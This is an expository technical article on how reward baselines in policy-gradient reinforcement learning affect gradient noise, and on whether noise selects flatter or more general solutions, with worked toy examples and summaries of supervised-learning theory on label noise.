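# Policy-gradient baselines, gradient noise and which policy is learned

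## Baselines, noise and the question of what training selects

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Today the policy is usually a neural network with very many adjustable parameters. Policy-gradient methods train the policy directly by moving these parameters in the direction that raises expected reward fastest, which is called the policy gradient. Lehmann (2024), in *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attributes the appeal of these methods partly to the fact that they handle continuous actions, such as steering angles, easily and change the policy more smoothly during learning.

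Nobody can compute the policy gradient exactly in a realistic problem, because that would mean averaging over every action the system might take and everything that might follow. Practitioners estimate it from sampled actions instead. These estimates are noisy, and since the 1980s a common remedy has been to subtract a number, called the baseline, from the reward. Subtracting it changes how much the updates vary around their average without changing the average itself.

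It is less obvious whether a baseline changes anything else. In supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples, there is evidence that noise in the updates makes networks favour some solutions over others. If noise in policy gradients has a similar effect, a better baseline would weaken that effect by reducing the noise.

### The estimate, with and without a baseline

In a simple example, a phone app picks one of two lunch places for its owner every day. The owner always rates the noodle bar 8 and the sandwich shop 6, but the app starts without these ratings. Its policy has a single parameter, θ, and picks the noodle bar with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)).

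After each lunch the app needs to know which way to move θ. The score, s, is the gradient of the log-probability of the sampled action, and it points toward parameter values that would make that action more likely. Here s equals 1 − p after noodles and −p after sandwiches. With R for the reward and b for the baseline, the gradient estimate from one lunch is

g = (R − b)s

and the app adds α times g to θ, where α is a small step size. The weight R − b is the advantage of the sampled action.

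When p is one half and there is no baseline, a noodle lunch gives a gradient estimate of 8 × 0.5 = +4, and a sandwich lunch gives 6 × (−0.5) = −3. The average is +0.5, which is the correct gradient, but both estimates are far from it, and half the time the app moves toward sandwiches. With a baseline of 7, noodles give 1 × 0.5 = +0.5, and sandwiches give (−1) × (−0.5) = +0.5. The average is still +0.5, but there is no noise because both lunches give the same estimate.

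The average survives for any choice of b, and the proof takes two lines, with π(a) for the probability of action a:

E[(R − b)s] = E[Rs] − b·E[s]

E[s] = Σ π(a)·∇π(a)/π(a) = ∇Σ π(a) = ∇1 = 0

Action probabilities always sum to one, so raising the probability of one action lowers the total probability of the others, and the score averages to zero. Multiplying the score by a constant b leaves that average at zero. The argument works only if b is independent of the sampled action, but b may depend on the situation, earlier rewards or other samples drawn in the same situation.

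That last freedom matters for language models, where the situation is a prompt and the action is a whole written answer. A common method, called leave-one-out, draws several answers to the same prompt and uses the mean reward of the other answers as each one's baseline. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) uses the mean of the whole group and usually also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. The group mean includes the answer's own reward, which breaks the independence condition, but the effect is small. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) shows that without division by the standard deviation, the result differs from the leave-one-out version only by a factor of (G − 1)/G for a group of G answers, which adjusting the step size can offset.

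A more serious exception arises in large training systems, where the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model often assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. Engineers correct for this by weighting each sample by the ratio of the two probabilities, and they commonly cap extreme ratios. Han and Hu point out that after capping, the weighted score no longer averages to zero, so adding a constant to the reward changes the expected update.

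In the lunch app, suppose the training copy gives noodles a probability of 0.5, while the copy that chose the lunches gave them 0.2. The ratios are 2.5 for noodles and 0.625 for sandwiches. If the ratios are capped at 2, the expected update is 0.1 without a baseline and 0.45 with a baseline of 7, against a true gradient of 0.5. The mismatch between the copies is deliberately large, but when engineers train language models in practice, a baseline still leaves the average update only approximately unchanged.

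### Why baselines are standard, and what textbooks make of them

Baselines are about as old as policy-gradient methods. In 1984, Richard Sutton experimented with "reinforcement comparison", which measures each reward against a running estimate of the expected reward. The standard reference is Williams's *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (1992), which introduced the REINFORCE family of algorithms. The O and R in the name stand for "offset reinforcement", the reward minus a baseline. Williams proved that the average update follows the gradient of expected reward whatever the baseline, and acknowledged that the theory therefore gave no basis for choosing one.

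One criterion for choosing a baseline is the variance of the gradient estimate. In 1990, Peter Dayan worked out which baseline minimizes this variance for a learner with two actions. *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Weaver and Tao, 2013; first appeared in 2001) covers problems in which an action also affects later rewards. Algorithms for these problems often use a discount factor, a number below one that reduces the credit an action gets for distant rewards. Heavy discounting reduces variance but biases the estimate. Weaver and Tao proved that as the discount factor approaches one, the best constant baseline approaches the long-run average reward.

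They also checked this on a three-state system, computing 300 gradient estimates for each combination of baseline and discount factor. The best baseline was about 0.6 times the average reward at a discount factor of 0.4, and very near the average reward at 0.99. They noted that an earlier analysis had attributed a bias to baselines other than the average reward without noticing that the coefficient on that bias was zero.

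Most of the field now uses a baseline that varies with the situation. The value baseline is the reward expected from the current situation under the current policy, and a second network usually learns to predict it. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) gives the textbook account, in which an action that does better than expected becomes more likely and an outcome that exactly matches the expectation produces no update. Without subtracting the baseline, learning is slow and unstable. On this view, a baseline affects the variance of the gradient estimate, and therefore the speed and steadiness of learning, but not what the system eventually learns.

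Optimization theory gives the view a precise form. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, quote the standard bound before arguing against relying on it. Write J for the expected reward and L for a limit on how quickly its gradient can change. Then one step of size α satisfies

expected gain in J ≥ (α − Lα²/2)·‖E[g]‖² − (Lα²/2)·Var[g]

The baseline affects only the second term, where variance reduces the guaranteed gain. A baseline that lowers the variance therefore raises that gain.

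Even within this picture, the value baseline does not always reduce noise. *ABC* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, works through a two-action problem with rewards of 1 and 0. When the better action has probability one half, the exact value baseline removes the noise completely. Once that probability passes two thirds, the same baseline gives a noisier estimate than no baseline, and at 0.9 the variance is 64 times as high as without a baseline. So in an experiment that compares training with and without a baseline, the runs with the baseline do not necessarily have less noise.

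### The same average can lead to different places

Two training runs with the same expected gradient can reach different policies. They would reach the same one if each step followed the expected gradient, but each run follows its own sequence of sampled updates, and each update changes the policy that draws the next sample. After a few steps the two runs have different parameters, and because the expected gradient depends on the current parameters, it can then differ between them too.

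Williams already knew of an example among the simplest REINFORCE algorithms. It directly adjusts the probability p of one of two actions, adding α(R − b)(1 − p) after that action and subtracting α(R − b)p after the other. With no baseline and rewards of 0 or 1, its expected update is always toward the better action, but it still has a nonzero probability of settling on the worse one. Williams compared it to a random walk between two absorbing barriers, which can end at the left barrier even if it drifts to the right on average.

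Suppose the lunch app uses this rule, with α at 0.05 and p starting at one half. Without a baseline, every sandwich lunch multiplies the probability of noodles by 0.7, because the rule makes any choice with a positive rating more likely, and sandwiches are rated 6. A few sandwich lunches in a row make noodles rare, which makes further sandwich lunches likely. About 13 runs in 100 never try the noodle bar. With a baseline of 7, a sandwich lunch instead multiplies the probability of noodles by 1.05, and a noodle lunch also raises it, so noodles become more likely in every run. The two versions nevertheless have exactly the same average step from any given value of p.

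Whether a policy can become permanently trapped depends on the update rule as well as the baseline. For the ordinary gradient in θ, Chung and colleagues prove a convergence result in a similar two-action problem. They also found that variance cannot fully explain the traps that do occur. Using the natural policy gradient, which rescales each step according to how strongly it alters the action probabilities, they compared baselines equally far above and below the minimum-variance one, which give the same variance. In a three-action problem, all the runs with the higher baseline reached the best action, but some runs with the lower one got stuck on the second best. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* reaches a compatible conclusion by proof. With natural gradients, the variance is unbounded with or without a value baseline, and the baseline helps mainly by making the updates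 less aggressive.

These results refute the claim that baselines affect only speed. They do not show that noise leads training to one kind of good policy rather than another, because in all of them the runs that went wrong ended with less reward.

The harder case is when the reward cannot distinguish between policies. Suppose the app also sees the length of each queue, and the noodle bar always has the shorter one during the months of training. A policy that picks the noodle bar and a policy that picks the shorter queue then make the same choices and earn the same ratings. They first choose differently on the day the noodle bar has the longer queue. Such policies are called reward-equivalent because they earn the same reward in training, though they may differ internally or in new situations. A large network can usually represent many of them. Where the equivalent policies are also the best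 available and form a connected region of parameter space, the expected gradient is zero throughout that region, so something other than the expected gradient must cause any movement within it.

### A conjecture in four parts

Gradient noise is the obvious candidate for that something else. It is the difference between a sampled gradient and its expected value, and it can be larger in some directions of parameter space than in others. If this noise reliably moved training toward one kind of solution, it would be an implicit regularizer, a preference among solutions that comes from the training procedure rather than the stated objective. (An explicit regularizer is a penalty that the designer adds to the objective.) The most common proposal is that noise favors flat solutions, whose loss or reward changes little when the parameters are slightly perturbed. Researchers hope that flat solutions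 also tend to work better on inputs that training did not cover.

Put together, these ideas give the conjecture that a better baseline, by quieting the gradient, also weakens a pressure toward flatter and more general policies. It consists of four claims:

1. The quality of the baseline makes a material difference to gradient noise in realistic training.
2. Gradient noise selects among reward-equivalent policies.
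3. The selection favours flatter or more general policies.
4. The result is a difference in behaviour, or in the strategy a network uses internally, outside the training situations.

Each of these can fail while the others hold. A baseline affects only the noise that comes from sampling actions. It can't change the noise that comes from which prompts or situations are in a batch, so if that noise dominates, even an excellent baseline will hardly change the total.

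Selection could also fail because the noise dies out too early. In the lunch app, the score after a noodle lunch is 1 − p, so whatever the baseline, the updates shrink toward zero as the app becomes certain of noodles, and a policy that has stopped moving cannot drift toward a flatter region. Alternatively, the noise may persist but push in no consistent direction. Different runs would then end at different reward-equivalent policies, with no common tendency.

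A consistent direction need not be toward flatness. Policy-gradient noise depends on the policy and the rewards, so it may not have the shape that matters in supervised learning. Flatness is also a property of the parameters. The app that follows the queue and the app that follows the noodles could be equally flat, or the one its owner would not want could be flatter.

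## How a baseline changes the size and shape of the noise

In a network with many parameters, the size of the gradient noise is the variance of the gradient estimate summed over all parameters, and its shape is how that variance is spread across the directions of parameter space. A baseline affects both, and we can calculate its effect exactly for one sampled action in one situation.

### The covariance of the estimate

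The estimate is still g = (R − b)s, but s is now a vector with one entry per parameter. Writing ∇J for the true gradient, the covariance matrix of the estimate is

Cov(g) = E[(R − b)² s sᵀ] − ∇J ∇Jᵀ

Each diagonal entry is the variance of one parameter's estimate, and the other entries record how errors in different parameters go together. Adding up the diagonal gives the total variance:

Var(g) = E[(R − b)²‖s‖²] − ‖∇J‖²

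Only the first term depends on b. Its derivative is zero when E[(R − b)‖s‖²] = 0, so the minimum-variance baseline is

b* = E[R‖s‖²] / E[‖s‖²]

This baseline is an average reward, with each action weighted by the squared length of its score. Actions with long scores move the parameters furthest, so a poorly centred reward adds the most noise to their updates.

The value baseline is the ordinary average, E[R]. Chung and colleagues write the gap between b* and the value baseline as b* − E[R] = Cov(R, ‖s‖²)/E[‖s‖²], which is zero if reward and squared score length are uncorrelated. During training they usually become negatively correlated, because good actions become likely and likely actions have short scores. The value baseline then lies above b*.

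Moving the baseline a distance d away from b* changes the covariance to

Cov(b* + d) = Cov(b*) − 2d·E[(R − b*) s sᵀ] + d²F

where F = E[s sᵀ] is the Fisher matrix. The diagonal of the middle matrix adds up to E[(R − b*)‖s‖²], which is zero by the definition of b*. The middle term therefore moves variance between directions without changing the total, and it reverses when d changes sign. Two baselines equally far above and below b* give the same amount of noise in different shapes.

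If every action in a situation earns the same reward, b* equals that reward and every term except d²F vanishes. All the noise then comes from the baseline's error, so a perfect baseline eliminates it.

### Two actions

With a single parameter, noise has a size but no shape. Suppose the two lunch places earn rewards of 1 and 0, and p is the probability of the better one. The score is 1 − p after the better choice and −p after the worse one, which gives F = p(1 − p), b* = 1 − p and

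Var(g) = p(1 − p)(b − (1 − p))²

At p = 0.5, the variance is 0.0625 without a baseline, zero with a baseline of 0.5, and 0.5625 with a baseline of either −1 or 2. With both −1 and 2, the estimate is +1 half the time and −0.5 the other half, but the action that produces +1 is different. A baseline of −1 makes the sampled action more likely, while a baseline of 2 makes it less likely, and this affects the data the policy collects next.

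The formula also explains why a value baseline can make the gradient noisier than no baseline, as *ABC* found. At p = 0.9 the worse action is rare, but its score is nine times as long as the better action's, so its reward of zero gets most of the weight in the average. This makes b* only 0.1, which is much closer to zero, the equivalent of no baseline, than to the value of 0.9.

At p = 0.9, the variance with the value baseline is still modest in absolute terms, at 0.058. This is slightly less than the variance with no baseline at p = 0.5. But the true gradient, p(1 − p), has also shrunk, and the variance is about 7 times its square. At p = 0.99 the variance falls to 0.0095, but the ratio rises to about 97 because the squared gradient shrinks faster than the variance.

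This noise-to-signal ratio also varies widely across policies in continuous control. Han and Yang (2026), in *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator*, computed it exactly, without a baseline, for linear systems in which the policy adds Gaussian noise to its actions. The ratio typically rose as training approached the optimum. In one-step problems where the spread of the starting states, σ₀, is much larger than the spread of the action noise, σ, the ratio grows like σ₀²/σ². The best policy in these problems is deterministic, so the ratio grows without limit as training pushes σ toward zero.

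A value baseline could greatly reduce the noise here, because it subtracts the part of the reward that depends only on the starting state, and that part produces the fastest-growing term in their formula. In the one-step problem, the ratio would then stay bounded as σ shrinks, unless the policy's average response to the state were already close to optimal.

### Three actions

The noise has a shape only when there is more than one parameter. Suppose a salad bar rated 4 joins the noodle bar (8) and the sandwich shop (6). The app now has one parameter per place, and it picks each place with probability proportional to the exponential of that place's parameter. When all three are equally likely, b* is 6. The table gives the variance of the gradient estimate for each parameter.

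| Baseline | Noodles | Sandwiches | Salad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.963 | 0.519 | 0.074 | 1.556 |
| 6 | 0.296 | 0.296 | 0.296 | 0.889 |
| 7 | 0.074 | 0.519 | 0.963 | 1.556 |

With a baseline of 7, every lunch raises the noodle parameter, by 0.67 after noodles, 0.33 after sandwiches and 1 after salad (before multiplying by the step size). With a baseline of 5, the changes are +2, −0.33 and +0.33. The average change is 0.67 in both cases, but the changes are much more scattered with the baseline of 5. The low baseline concentrates the noise in the parameter of the best place, and the high one in that of the worst.

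Even the best baseline leaves a variance of 0.889. A baseline is one number per situation, and with more than two actions, one number usually cannot cancel all the noise from sampling actions.

### Noise that a baseline cannot remove

Real training has other sources of noise. Ratings may be random, and each batch contains only some of the possible situations. Write x for the situation and q for the average reward of an action in it. The total variance then splits into three parts:

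Var(g) = E[Var(R | x, a)·‖s‖²] + E[Var((q − b)s | x)] + Var(∇J(x))

The terms measure the noise from random rewards, from sampling actions, and from sampling situations. The baseline appears only in the middle one.

In the original lunch app at even odds, the gradient's variance of 12.25 came entirely from sampling actions, and the baseline of 7 removed it. If the owner's moods give the ratings a variance of 1, they add 0.25 to the gradient's variance whatever the baseline. If the moods are steady but the owner's preference reverses on half of all days, and the app's one parameter is shared across both kinds of day, the gradient is +0.5 on half the days and −0.5 on the other half. No baseline can reduce the resulting variance, which is also 0.25.

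Tucker and colleagues used a decomposition of this kind in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines* (2018) to check several papers that had reported large gains from baselines that depend on the action as well as the situation. These baselines come with a correction that keeps the average gradient unchanged. They found that the learned versions did not reduce variance below that of an ordinary baseline on the usual benchmarks, and traced the reported gains to differences between the published code and the methods in the papers.

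For language models, the choice of prompts is a substantial source of noise. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) isolates this noise in an experiment that holds fixed the model, the number of sampled answers and the baseline, which was each prompt's known pass rate. Sampling the same number of answers from fewer prompts increased the variance of the gradient, most strongly when the prompts were a varied mix.

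When a method estimates the baseline from a group of answers, a larger group gives a better baseline but leaves room for fewer prompts on a fixed budget. The most accurate baseline the budget allows therefore does not generally give the least noisy gradient. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) splits the error of GRPO's gradient into three components and derives the group size that minimizes their sum.

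### Baselines in use

The traditional choice is a critic, the learned network behind the value baseline. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), for years the default method for training language models on human feedback, uses one. Besides supplying the baseline, the critic can stand in for rewards that have yet to arrive:

k-step advantage = next k rewards + predicted value after k steps − predicted value now

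Leaving out discounting, PPO averages advantage estimates that use k actual rewards and then the critic's prediction of the rest, with a parameter λ setting the weights for different k. At λ = 1, only actual rewards count and the critic is purely a baseline. Below 1, predictions replace some of the later rewards. This removes noise from later events that a baseline could not remove, but errors in the predictions then change the average gradient.

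In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They compared PPO's gradient with GRPO's on the same policies, using about two million trajectories to estimate the true gradient. PPO had the lower noise-to-signal ratio in 66 of 90 comparisons, but GRPO's average gradient was always closer in direction to the true gradient. PPO and GRPO therefore differ in their average update as well as their noise, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of noise.

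The leave-one-out mean needs no critic. It is an unbiased estimate of the prompt's value, with variance Var(R)/(G − 1) for a group of G answers. If the length of the score vector is unrelated to reward, the baseline's error multiplies the average squared length of one answer's gradient estimate by G/(G − 1), compared with using the exact value. The increase is about 14% for groups of 8, 1.6% for 64 and 0.4% for 256. GRPO's group mean behaves the same way apart from its constant factor.

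Measurements agree with this arithmetic. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) uses simulations to compare the GRPO gradient estimate with one that has no baseline and one that has an oracle baseline, computed from information unavailable in training. The estimate with no baseline had the largest error throughout, and at a group size of 8 the GRPO estimate was already close to the oracle. In a training experiment in *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026), the policy learned from 64 answers per problem, with the baseline estimated from either those 64 or a larger set of 256. Using the larger set for the baseline made a negligible difference. Learning from all 256 answers did help, which the paper attributes to broader exploration.

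The first link of the conjecture is that baseline quality materially affects noise. The case for this is strong when comparing no baseline with a reasonable one, but weak when comparing two precise estimates of the same mean. Baseline quality can matter more where the mean itself is a poor target for the baseline.

In a long conversation, GRPO gives every turn the same baseline, although the expected reward changes as the conversation goes well or badly. *SocialRL* (2026) derives the extra variance this causes, compared with a baseline that tracks the expected reward at each turn. The extra variance is never negative, and larger groups cannot remove it because it does not come from sampling error.

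Another case is a group whose answers have scores of very different lengths. An answer's score is the sum of the scores of its tokens, the words or word fragments from which a model builds text. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, found that the squared length of this sum varies widely within a group, so the plain mean is not b*. At each position in the text they instead weight every answer's reward by the squared token scores it has accumulated so far. Computing these exactly would be too expensive, so they approximate each one from the model's output probabilities:

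squared score ≈ 1 − 2π(y) + Σ π(v)²

Here y is the sampled token and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With only two possible tokens, the result is 0.5 when they are equally likely and 0.0002 when the sampled token had probability 0.99, so tokens that the model was almost certain to choose contribute very little.

With this baseline, groups of 4 answers matched the performance of groups of 32 with other baselines, and training used over 65% fewer tokens. In runs on an 8-billion-parameter model, the methods it was compared with learned for hundreds of steps and then collapsed as the gradient suddenly surged, while training with this baseline remained stable. Outside language models, Keane and Gao (2022) reached a milder conclusion about the value baseline. In *Variance Reduction for Score Functions Using Optimal Baselines*, they derived the best situation-dependent baseline for problems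 with many steps. They constructed examples in which the value baseline is arbitrarily worse, but usually found the two similar.

### From a noisy gradient to a noisy update

Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) multiplies the gradient estimate by a fixed step size, so a less noisy estimate gives a less noisy update. Most large training runs rescale the gradient before applying the step size, and the rescaling often depends on the noise.

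GRPO usually divides each prompt's advantages by the standard deviation of its rewards, which rescales each prompt's gradient separately. For a prompt that the model solves half the time, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the division doubles the gradient and quadruples its variance. For a prompt it solves 1% of the time, the gradient becomes about 10 times as large and its variance about 100 times. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a corresponding lower bound on the noise that is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. The division scales signal and noise together on any one prompt, but it increases the share of the batch's noise that comes from prompts with rare successes or rare failures.

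The division can still help for other reasons. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a prompt's reward variance limits how sharply its objective curves, so the division takes larger steps where the objective is smoother. The paper's proof of faster convergence assumes exact gradients for each prompt, so the proven benefit does not come from reducing the noise of sampling answers. In its experiments, the division helped a 1.5-billion-parameter model but made no statistically detectable difference at 7 billion.

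Adam, the standard optimizer for large networks, scales each parameter's update separately, dividing a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. Noise in the gradient increases this denominator. Suppose a parameter has a true gradient of 0.1 and noise with a standard deviation of 1. Ignoring momentum (the averaging of the gradient itself), the denominator is √(0.1² + 1²), or about 1. The average step is then about 0.1 times the learning rate, and the random part has a standard deviation of about 1 times the learning rate. If a better baseline halves the standard deviation of the noise, the denominator falls to 0.51. The average step nearly doubles, to 0.196 times the learning rate, while the random part barely changes, at 0.98 times the learning rate.

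*When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses the extreme version of this, an optimizer that uses only the sign of each gradient entry. When noise dominates, the optimizer's average step is proportional to the true gradient divided by the standard deviation of the noise. In the paper's regression model, halving that standard deviation quarters the noise per unit of progress under SGD but only halves it under the sign-based optimizer. The theory concerns supervised learning. In language-model pretraining, it described sign-based optimizers better than the earlier SGD theory did.

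In a region of reward-equivalent policies, the true gradient is zero, so Adam divides the noise by a running average of its own size. If a baseline halves the noise, the random steps end up as large as before once that average has caught up. Adam also scales each parameter separately, which largely removes differences in variance between parameters. The baseline can still matter if it removes almost all the noise or changes how errors in different parameters are correlated.

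Gradient clipping works similarly, but on the whole gradient at once. It shrinks any gradient longer than a set maximum, often 1. With that maximum, a true gradient of length 0.2 and noise of length 4, clipping shrinks the estimate about fourfold and leaves an average step of about 0.05. With noise of length 2, the average step is about 0.1. In their control tasks, Wei and colleagues gave every update the same length, so progress depended on the angle between the estimate and the true gradient. They approximate the expected cosine of this angle as c/√(1 + ν/B), where c is the cosine for the average gradient, ν is the noise-to-signal ratio and B is the batch size. The median error of this formula in HalfCheetah was 0.003. When noise dominates, halving its standard deviation roughly doubles the cosine and therefore the effective step.

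An experiment that swaps baselines at one learning rate may therefore be comparing step sizes as much as noise levels. *Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods* (2023) reports a related result for a different variance-reduction technique. On robot-control tasks, the technique beat the plain policy gradient at a small fixed step size, but the plain method did consistently better once the step sizes were tuned.

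Plain SGD would give a cleaner comparison, and it now looks practical for language models. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained models with GRPO using both SGD and AdamW, a common variant of Adam. On an 8-billion-parameter model with answers limited to about 3,000 tokens, SGD averaged 55.8 across six benchmarks and AdamW averaged 55.6, though SGD needed a much larger learning rate. They also found that Adam's denominators varied 22 times less across parameters in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning. This is weaker evidence that Adam's separate scaling of each parameter is unimportant, because the denominators were also smaller overall and Adam's effect depends on their ratios.

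## How gradient noise selects solutions in supervised learning

The best evidence that gradient noise selects among solutions comes from supervised learning. Training there reduces a loss, which measures how far a network's outputs are from the labels. A large network can usually fit its training data exactly in many ways. These exact fits correspond to reward-equivalent policies, and the gradient of the loss is zero at each of them.

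Theorists have learned most from label noise, a new random error added to the training target at each step. Ordinary SGD is also noisy because it estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples, but that noise disappears once the network fits every example. Label noise persists, so its long-run effect is easier to analyse.

### Two parameters and one noisy label

Suppose a network has two parameters, u and v, and outputs uv. Its only training example has label 1. Every pair with uv = 1 fits the example perfectly, including (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (10, 0.1), and these pairs form a curve in parameter space.

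Some of these fits are flatter than others. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, is a common measure of sharpness. If the loss is ½(uv − 1)², the trace at a perfect fit is

tr H = u² + v²

This is 2 at (1, 1), 4.25 at (2, 0.5) and about 100 at (10, 0.1). The fits with u = v are the flattest.

Now let the label be 1.5 or 0.5 at each step, with equal probability. Write r for the residual, the output minus the noisy label, and α for the step size. The update is

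u ← u − αrv

v ← v − αru

Squaring both lines and subtracting makes the terms in 2αruv cancel, which leaves

u² − v² ← (u² − v²)(1 − α²r²)

So when |αr| < 1, any step with a nonzero residual brings u² and v² closer together, whatever the residual's sign.

Suppose training starts at (2, 0.5) with a step size of 0.1. A label of 1.5 moves the network to (2.025, 0.6), and a label of 0.5 moves it to (1.975, 0.4). The average of these two points is the starting point, so the noise in the step averages to zero. Yet u² − v² falls from 3.75 to 3.741 in both cases. Later steps pull uv back toward 1 without undoing this change, so the network gradually moves along the curve of perfect fits. The value of u² − v² halves roughly every 250 steps, and the network eventually fluctuates around (1, 1).

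Without label noise, a network at (2, 0.5) has a residual of zero and stays there, so the drift requires something that keeps the residual away from zero. The drift scales with the square of the residual, so halving the label noise makes it about four times slower. In a policy-gradient version of the example, the advantage times the score would take the residual's place.

The effect also depends on how the noise acts on u and v. Label noise moves each in proportion to the other. Adding independent random numbers of equal variance to u and v would instead leave the average of u² − v² unchanged. With small steps, u² − v² would then wander randomly, and its spread would grow over time.

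In this example the selection has no effect on behaviour. If the network takes an input x and outputs uvx, all pairs (u, v) that fit the example at x = 1 perfectly also agree on every other input. Moving from (2, 0.5) to (1, 1) therefore reaches a flatter minimum without changing any predictions.

### General theorems and their conditions

Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, extended the idea to networks of any width, depth and architecture. Their theorem assumes a squared loss, independent and bounded label noise of constant variance, and a network whose output varies smoothly with its parameters. Under these conditions, a perfect fit attracts nearby training runs if and only if it is a local minimum, among perfect fits, of

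reg(θ) = (1/n) Σ ‖∇h(xᵢ, θ)‖²

Here h is the network's output, θ its parameters and n the number of training examples. The quantity measures how strongly the outputs on the training data respond to changes in the parameters. In the two-parameter network it equals u² + v².

Blanc and colleagues also trained small networks to draw a curve through 12 points. Without label noise, five runs produced five different curves that fitted the points exactly but depended heavily on the starting parameters. With label noise, ten runs converged on simple curves close to straight lines between the points. These networks first fitted the data and simplified the curve only much later, as the theory predicts.

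The theorem is local, however. It settles whether training leaves a particular fit, but the movement it guarantees is too small to affect predictions. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, removed this limitation. They proved that SGD with label noise comes close to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, of a modified loss:

L(θ) + λR(θ), with λ = ασ²/B

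L is the original loss, σ is the size of the label noise and B is the batch size. For small steps, the penalty R is close to a quarter of the trace of the Hessian. The proof requires a smooth network, a starting point near a perfect fit, a step size below a stability limit and a technical condition on how the gradient fades near a perfect fit. The proof does not guarantee that training finds the flattest fit.

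Halving the noise σ cuts the penalty's weight λ to a quarter. But λ also grows with the step size, so an engineer who quadruples the step size because the gradient is less noisy would restore the original weight.

To test the theory, Damian and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten categories. They started from two solutions that classified every training image correctly but did poorly on test images. One came from training that used the whole dataset at every step, and its test accuracy was 76%. The other came from first making the network memorize random labels, and its test accuracy was 48%. Ordinary SGD would have stayed at either solution, since its noise vanishes there. With random label flips, the first network reached the accuracy of normal SGD training, and the second came within one percentage point of it. The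 trace of the Hessian fell as test accuracy rose.

These results depend on a special property of label noise, that its covariance is proportional to the Hessian near a perfect fit. The noise therefore pushes hardest in the directions in which the loss is steepest. In *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, Li, Wang and Arora (2021) derived the long-run movement for noise of any covariance, in the limit of very small steps. They assumed that the perfect fits form a smooth surface and that the Hessian has the same rank everywhere on it.

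They found that gradient noise moves the network in two ways. Noise along the surface of solutions that fit the training data makes the network move randomly among them. Noise that pushes the network off the surface causes a steady drift, because the gradient that pulls it back also has a small component along the surface. Label noise causes only this drift, which reduces the trace of the Hessian. Noise with a different covariance can cause both kinds of movement, and its drift does not necessarily lead to flatter solutions.

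Some gradient noise may not consistently favor one kind of solution. Damian and colleagues analyzed general noise and found that the penalty it implies can change as the parameters move. They also constructed an example in which ordinary minibatch SGD cycles forever.

### When the selected fit makes different predictions

Selection changes predictions when the perfect fits disagree about new inputs. Suppose the lunch app now predicts whether the owner will rate a meal above or below average. Its prediction is

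v₁²x₁ + v₂²x₂ + v₃²x₃

where x₁ is +1 if the queue is short and −1 if it is long, x₂ is +1 on sunny days and −1 on others, and x₃ is +1 for the noodle bar. On every training day the owner ate at the noodle bar, and either the queue was short or the sun was shining, but never both. The rating was always +1.

If all three parameters are 1, the app predicts 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 on each of these days, which is correct. On the first sunny day with a short queue, it would predict 3, while an app that ignored the queue and the weather would predict 1. Both apps fit the training data perfectly, so training without noise would not change the first.

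Label noise does not. Whenever x₁ and x₂ have opposite signs, one step gives

v₁v₂ ← v₁v₂(1 − 4α²r²)

This is the same kind of multiplier as in the two-parameter network. The product v₁v₂ shrinks at every noisy step, while the training data keep v₁² and v₂² approximately equal, so v₁ and v₂ both go to zero. The app stops using the queue and the weather, and its prediction for the new day falls from 3 to 1.

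In *Shape Matters*, HaoChen, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved a much more general result for models of this form, covering problems with far more features than training examples, where only a few features affect the label. With enough label noise and a suitable step-size schedule, SGD recovers the true weights even from very large starting parameters. Gradient descent without noise instead converges to a solution near its starting point that fits the training data perfectly but uses many irrelevant features and predicts poorly.

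Li and colleagues later reduced the number of examples needed. If k of d features matter, training with label noise needs on the order of k ln d examples, while noise-free training from large starting parameters needs on the order of d. Ignoring constant factors, finding 10 relevant features among 10,000 would take about 92 examples in the first case and 10,000 in the second.

Spherical Gaussian noise, which has equal variance in every direction, does not have this effect. HaoChen and colleagues proved that even when every true weight is zero, training with such noise never settles into a stable distribution if there are at most a third as many examples as features. This is because the noise does not depend on the parameters. Label noise moves each parameter in proportion to its current size, so small parameters tend to stay small.

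A random walk that multiplies a number by 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability at each step shows how this works. The average over all runs never changes. But one step up and one step down together multiply the number by 0.75, so nearly every run approaches zero, where the steps are tiny.

This preference for places where the noise is weak is distinct from the preference for flat solutions, and HaoChen and colleagues argue that it can be stronger. In their model, flatness alone would not be enough to select the true fit, because a vast number of bad fits are only slightly sharper than the true one.

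Whether the selection improves predictions depends on how many features actually matter, and both theorems assume that few do. If the owner did care about the queue and the weather, label noise would have moved the lunch app from a correct model to a wrong one.

### Training real networks with little or no noise

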